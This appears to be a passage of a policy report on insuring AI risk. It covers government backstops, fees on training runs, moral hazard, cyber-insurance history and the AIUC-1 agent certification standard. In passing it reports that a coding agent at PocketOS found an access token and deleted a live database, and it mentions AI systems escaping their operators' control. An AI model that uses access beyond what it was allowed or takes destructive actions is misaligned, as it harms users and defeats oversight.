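| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $28 billion | $60 billion |
| AI developers | $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Government | $39.5 billion | $32 billion | Nothing |

A terrorist attack usually hits some insurers much harder than others, whereas a faulty model could affect nearly all of them at once. An AI programme modelled on the federal terrorism insurance programme might therefore do little for insurers when they all face losses together, which is the case that worries them most. It would also do nothing for a business whose policy excluded AI, unless Congress required insurers to offer AI cover, as it did for terrorism.

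Under the terrorism model, developers would pay only as ordinary buyers of insurance. In the case where the government paid $32 billion, the present formula would require it to recover about $43 billion through surcharges on commercial policies. Much of that would come from businesses uninvolved in the failure, including some that had never used AI. Trout and colleagues prefer the nuclear model, partly because they consider the terrorism programme a subsidy.

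Any backstop would put public money behind private companies. Tran asks what would justify this for AI, which does not always produce a clear public good as vaccination does. Trout and colleagues reply that the government already bears much of the risk, because it cannot credibly promise to withhold help from the public after a disaster. If it commits in advance, it can demand something in return, such as fees or security measures. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce.

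This is a good argument for a backstop only if the government charges developers for it. A free guarantee has a cost even in years without a disaster, as it does for terrorism, although CSIS argues that a backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing" if private insurance develops well. If the $60 billion failure has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, the government's promise to pay $39.5 billion has an expected cost of nearly $40 million a year.

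CSIS wants Congress to introduce the backstop in stages and to collect data on AI losses first, because a programme designed without data could be far too large or too small. But a catastrophe could happen before the data is collected. Congress took 14 months to create the terrorism programme after the 2001 attacks. It could reduce the delay after an AI catastrophe by settling the rules and the developers' contributions now, and adjusting the amounts as it learned more.

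### Who decides that a catastrophe has happened

A backstop pays only if someone decides that an event qualifies. CSIS recommends that the law specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total losses must be, and who certifies the event, a role the Treasury Secretary has for terrorism. CSIS warns that without clear rules, lawsuits over whether an event qualifies could take up the programme's first decade.

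Unlike a reactor accident, a model failure might consist of thousands of small losses in different industries, each of which could have another cause. Suppose the law lets a backstop pay only if a single failure causes at least $5 billion of losses, and 20,000 firms each report losing $300,000, for a total of $6 billion. If investigators attribute 4,000 of these losses to ordinary staff mistakes, the total falls to $4.8 billion, and the other 16,000 firms get nothing from the backstop because of decisions about other firms' claims.

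The law could soften this by letting payments rise gradually once losses passed a lower threshold, so that less depended on any single classification. It could also assign independent investigators to determine whether the losses had a common cause, and leave the Treasury to add them up afterwards. The investigators would need the developer's records and access to the model version involved, so the developer would have to keep both.

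Leaving the whole decision to one politician would be risky, because a Treasury Secretary might avoid certifying an event in order to save public money or protect a developer that the government considered important. The Treasury has never certified a terrorist attack under the existing act, so the United States has no record of how well certification works under pressure.

### State-supported insurance in China

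The Chinese government is using insurance to speed up the adoption of new technology, whereas American proposals concentrate on rare disasters. On 2 March 2026, four Chinese government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on technology insurance. According to CSIS, the guidelines make AI a priority for specialised insurance policies, alongside fields such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. They also call for a coordinated national system of risk reserves to support these policies, with pilots in the Beijing region, the Yangtze River Delta and the area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou.

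A state-supported reserve could help insurers offer cover before they have enough data to price it well. CSIS contrasts this approach with the United States, where insurers are asking regulators to let them exclude AI from their cover. China's state-controlled insurer PICC already sells a policy for generative AI that covers claims over intellectual property, people's likenesses and reputational damage. These are ordinary business risks, so the policy does not show that Chinese insurers would pay for a model failure that affected thousands of firms.

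Premiums for technology insurance in China grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for insurance as a whole. This growth came before the new guidelines and includes many technologies besides AI, so it is little evidence of whether the guidelines work. If insurers charge too little because the government wants rapid adoption, the reserve will have to cover the shortfall. CSIS does not recommend that the United States copy the system, which relies on state-controlled insurers in a country where companies face far fewer lawsuits.

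### Fees for disasters that no insurer can cover

Trout argues that governments should charge developers for creating the risk of a disaster that destroys most of the economy, even though no fund could compensate people for one. Under his proposal, anyone training a model above a certain size, measured in "effective compute", would have to pay a fee for each training run. Effective compute is the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer used them. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters that private insurers could not.

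The fee would reflect the chance of each disaster and the harm it would do. If a training run had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the fee would be $100 million. The developer would have to pay it before training began, when it could still choose a safer design or a smaller model. By contrast, a lawsuit comes after the harm, and Weil's proposed punitive damages would apply only after a near miss.

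The US government once charged nuclear operators indemnity fees proportional to each plant's maximum power output, so a careful operator paid the same as a careless one with a plant of equal size. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same flaw, so Trout would adjust it with estimates from regular surveys of experts and developers.

Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so that it could not lower the fee by understating the risk. A developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger from its rivals, since its answers would still affect their fees. The independent experts in the survey would limit this problem, and companies that colluded would face fines.

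He would also spend the fees on safety research that all developers could use, through a method called quadratic financing. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money according to how many of them contributed:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government provides $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The method rewards research that several developers find useful, but a developer could cheat by splitting its contribution among companies that it secretly controlled.

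None of this settles how large the fee should be. Even experts who answer honestly could disagree by a factor of 50, as they once did about nuclear accidents, in which case the $100 million fee could just as easily be $5 billion.

Human extinction is the hardest case, because nobody would be alive to collect compensation. Some people who worry about it have therefore suggested "apocalypse insurance", in which developers would pay everyone on Earth in advance. The moral argument is that a company should not put other people's lives at risk without paying them, especially when it could never compensate them later.

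Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing everyone, and the fee values each life at $1 million. The developer owes each of the world's 8 billion people $1, or about $8 billion in total, which a very large company might be able to pay. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the developer owes each person $1,000, or about $8 trillion in total, and the fee amounts to a ban. Informed people's estimates of the danger differ by at least a factor of 1,000.

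A betting market could not easily settle the disagreement, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out. Someone who feared extinction could take money now and promise to repay more if the world survived, but the price would depend partly on interest rates and on whether the other side trusted the promise. A developer might also argue that it owed nothing because its technology would make everyone richer. A government that accepted this argument would be letting the developer offset a present risk with benefits it had only predicted.

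## Whether insurance would make AI safer

People who want AI companies to buy insurance usually hope it will both compensate victims and make developers and deployers more careful than they would be without it. Evidence that an insurer improved some of its customers' practices is not enough to show that insurance has this second effect.

Suppose 100 firms use AI agents without insurance, and 60 of them have staff check the agents' work. All 100 then buy insurance. Twenty of the 60 stop checking because the insurer will pay for most mistakes, but the insurer's conditions lead 30 of the 40 that had not been checking to start. Seventy firms now check, so insurance has made AI safer. If the conditions had led only ten to start, 50 firms would check and insurance would have made AI less safe, even though the insurer could truthfully say that ten firms had become more careful.

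### What an insurer can do

An insurer can charge careful customers less, refuse to cover careless ones, inspect them during the policy, and reject claims from those who break its conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, a December 2025 paper by Trout, adds that insurers can also conduct safety research and lobby. For example, American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

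Moral hazard works against these benefits, and it grows with the amount of cover. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence of it among insured drivers. He also cites a more encouraging study, in which safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor them and became 30% safer once monitored. Anyone comparing insured and uninsured AI companies would need to separate insurance's effect on behaviour from differences that existed beforehand, because careful companies may be more likely to buy it.

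Insurance can also make each use of AI safer while increasing the total harm. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, points out in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* that a racing driver wears a helmet and seatbelt to take corners faster. If insured companies' agents make 30% fewer errors per conversation but hold twice as many conversations, total errors rise by 40%. The extra conversations may well be worth the added errors, but insurers and victims will bear more losses.

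Many insurers are doing none of these things for AI. CSIS describes the industry as "regulating by withdrawal", because it excludes AI losses instead of setting standards. A business that loses its cover may use AI less, but it learns nothing from the exclusion about using AI more safely.

### The disappointment of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped insurers would get companies to adopt good security, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers. Insurers had claims data to show which precautions worked, and they could revise their terms every year, much faster than a regulator could rewrite its rules.

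The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little for security. Insurers mostly judged customers by long questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent $200,000 on better security might pay the same premium as before.

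Closer inspection would have cost insurers money and annoyed their customers. In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe pressure from brokers and clients to keep assessments light. An insurer that asked harder questions could lose business to a less demanding competitor.

Insurers also struggled to learn from their own claims. After a breach, they often supplied lawyers to oversee the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been missing, because a claimant could use the record in court. Leaving this out of the record could reduce what the customer owed, but it also deprived the insurer of evidence about which safeguards worked. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response.

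Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat this history, helping customers limit their liability without reducing the danger. They make exceptions for narrow performance guarantees and for visible, frequent accidents such as crashes of self-driving cars. For other AI risks, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now. The United States did not pass a general reporting law for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the experts' meeting.

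Their account is strong evidence that cyber insurers had poor tools for judging customers, but weaker evidence that insurance made no difference to security, because neither article compares breach rates at insured and uninsured companies. Tech Policy Press is more favourable, crediting insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on several controls to require of customers.

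Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. This is weak evidence that it improves safety, since an insurer can make money from insecure customers if it charges them enough. His better argument is that even a crude premium can discourage excessive use. If an insurer charged $1 for every 100 conversations, a company adding 10 million conversations would pay $100,000 more. That would give the company a reason to consider whether it needed them all, but not to check the AI's answers. A premium based on revenue might not encourage it to do either.

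### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's 2025 paper starts from how careful companies would be without insurance. If customers can see that a product is dangerous, they stop buying it, so the seller already has a reason to fix it. Bystanders can't put that pressure on the seller, so insurance has more room to improve safety where a rare accident could hurt many people who never bought the product.

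He thinks leading AI developers have several reasons to take too little care. They are racing for a very large market, their founders tend to be overconfident, and a big enough disaster would cost more than they could pay. Safety research also helps competitors who did not fund it. If a project costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of expected losses, spread equally over five developers, each developer saves only $20 million and has no financial reason to fund it alone. An insurer covering all five would save the full $100 million, so it should be glad to fund the project. If five rival insurers covered one developer each, each insurer would save only $20 million, and none would have a financial reason to fund the project alone.

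Whether insurers make the effort depends, in Trout's account, on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the market.

| | Insurers reduce harm more when | Deployers today | Leading developers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | It is large and keeps good safety records | Very many firms, most of them small buyers | A few large companies with detailed test records |
| Risk | Losses are catastrophic and liability is clear | Mostly modest losses, liability partly settled | Catastrophes possible, liability unsettled |
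| Insurer | It is a mutual or a specialist | General insurers and a few specialists | No mutual |
| Market | One insurer keeps the benefit of its safety work | Several competitors | Very little catastrophe cover on sale |

In Trout's reading of studies of pollution insurance, insurance sometimes increased small, frequent pollution but seems to have reduced disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Inspectors can check a tank for corrosion, but nobody has an equally reliable sign that an AI system is about to escape its operators' control. The studies are therefore better evidence that insurers try harder to prevent disasters when a lot of money is at stake than that their efforts would succeed for AI.

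Clear liability matters because an insurer can save money either by preventing an accident or by winning the lawsuit afterwards. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Trout credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945, though factories changed in many other ways in those years.

Under negligence law, a company that follows normal industry practice is usually safe from liability. An insurer covering a whole industry would therefore want every customer to meet that standard, but it could lose money if the standard rose. In Trout's view, such an insurer might even resist better safety research, and strict liability would remove the incentive to do so.

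Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's advisers on AI policy that insurance probably will not work without liability. In the earlier example, a faulty model cost the lender $40 million, but the contract limited the developer's liability to $2 million. The developer's insurer would therefore have had a financial reason to prevent only $2 million of the loss, however closely it inspected the model.

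Trout and his critics disagree less than their titles suggest. He accepts that an unaided market would probably insure catastrophic AI risk poorly, and he writes that even sceptics think a dedicated insurer with enough power over its customers can reduce losses. He thinks governments could bring one about, while Schwarcz and Wolff would rather regulate AI directly. Since no country has created such an insurer for AI, Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction is the better guide to the present market. Trout finished the research before he joined AIUC, which did not fund it.

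### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

AIUC has made the most developed attempt to connect safety tests with insurance. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and offers liability insurance to companies that sell agents and to their customers (Insurance Journal, 2025). The standard's July 2026 version has 51 requirements, some of them optional. Companies must, for example, limit the data an agent can reach, log what it does, and plan for its failures.

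Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The testers look for:

- weaknesses that attackers could exploit
- harmful answers
- answers outside the agent's job
- other dangers specific to the product
- invented facts
- unauthorised use of tools

LRQA, an assurance company that works with AIUC, says the testing involves thousands of simulated attacks each quarter. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, AIUC runs the technical tests itself, an auditor it has accredited checks the controls of the company being certified, and AIUC then issues the certificate. AIUC submitted the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

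A test of this kind might have helped PocketOS, whose coding agent found an access token and deleted a live database. Testers could have left a powerful token in a practice system to see whether the agent would use it. But certifying the agent would not have made PocketOS store its backups somewhere safer. AIUC-1 also requires only internal testing before a major change to an agent, and the next outside test could be nearly three months away.

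The AIUC-1 standard's requirements are weaker for the greatest dangers. To address catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, a company must "implement or document guardrails", but the standard does not specifically require outside tests of them. That may be reasonable for a customer service agent built on another company's model, but it would be a poor basis for insuring the developer of that model.

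Certification is supposed to lead to cheaper or broader cover. Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass the audit could get better terms. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that failing to meet requirements would affect a company's premium, as reckless driving affects the price of car insurance. No published schedule appears to give the size of the difference, so a company cannot easily work out whether a particular safeguard would pay for itself.

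UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs were among the first companies to adopt the standard. ElevenLabs, whose technology runs more than three million voice agents, says its certificate allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI cover for the first time, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. This is good evidence that certification can help a company get insured, but not that its agents cause fewer losses. No public study appears to compare claims from certified and uncertified agents.

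### Who gains from a certificate

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became too generous.

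AIUC's founders answer that it has a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt it directly. The strength of that incentive depends on how AIUC is paid. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns a commission on a partner insurer's policies, plus a contingent commission that typically depends on how profitable the policies are.

Suppose the policies bring in $10 million of premiums. AIUC receives 15%, or $1.5 million, and another 5%, or $500,000, if claims stay low. If a certified agent then causes a $20 million claim, the insurer pays it, while AIUC loses the $500,000 and some of its reputation. AIUC judged the agent safe but bears only a small part of the immediate cost. It still has a good deal to lose, because the insurer could end the arrangement.

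Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets the state approve up to five private bodies to certify developers in a pilot scheme. Because developers would typically choose and pay such bodies, the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory insurance would be better, since it would put insurers' own capital at stake. Compulsory insurance would be an improvement only if the insurer with the capital at stake inspects developers or controls whoever does. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few certifiers could create "correlated false confidence".

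### Why deployers and developers need different evidence

With enough deployers, insurers could find out whether certification reduces claims. Suppose 1% of uncertified firms have a claim each year and certification halves that rate. Researchers would need to follow about 4,700 firms in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the claim rates were 10% and 5%, about 430 firms in each group would be enough.

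Insurers have less reason to spend money inspecting any single deployer, because most of the policies are small. Automated tests can reduce the cost of inspection. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers work with model providers to monitor customers' controls, much as cyber insurers work with cloud companies. An insurer could then see that a customer had switched off a safeguard, if the customer agreed to share the information.

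Comparing claims cannot work for leading developers. Five developers would take 940 years to provide 4,700 yearly observations, and their models would be completely different long before then. An insurer would have to rely on inspections, tests and near misses, much as nuclear insurers do for reactors, though reactors change far more slowly.

This affects whether higher limits would show that the market is maturing. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. The highest limit for specialist AI cover today is half that. A larger policy could therefore make the insurer more careful, but the customer would also bear less of any loss.

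Suppose a developer faces a possible $1 billion loss that it could afford to pay, and its insurance limit rises from $50 million to $1 billion. The insurer takes on $950 million that the developer's shareholders would otherwise have lost. If the insurer can see the developer's precautions and charges less for good ones, the developer still gains by being careful. If the insurer can't see them, the developer loses most of its financial reason to prevent the accident. The people it might hurt are then in more danger, although they have a better chance of compensation.
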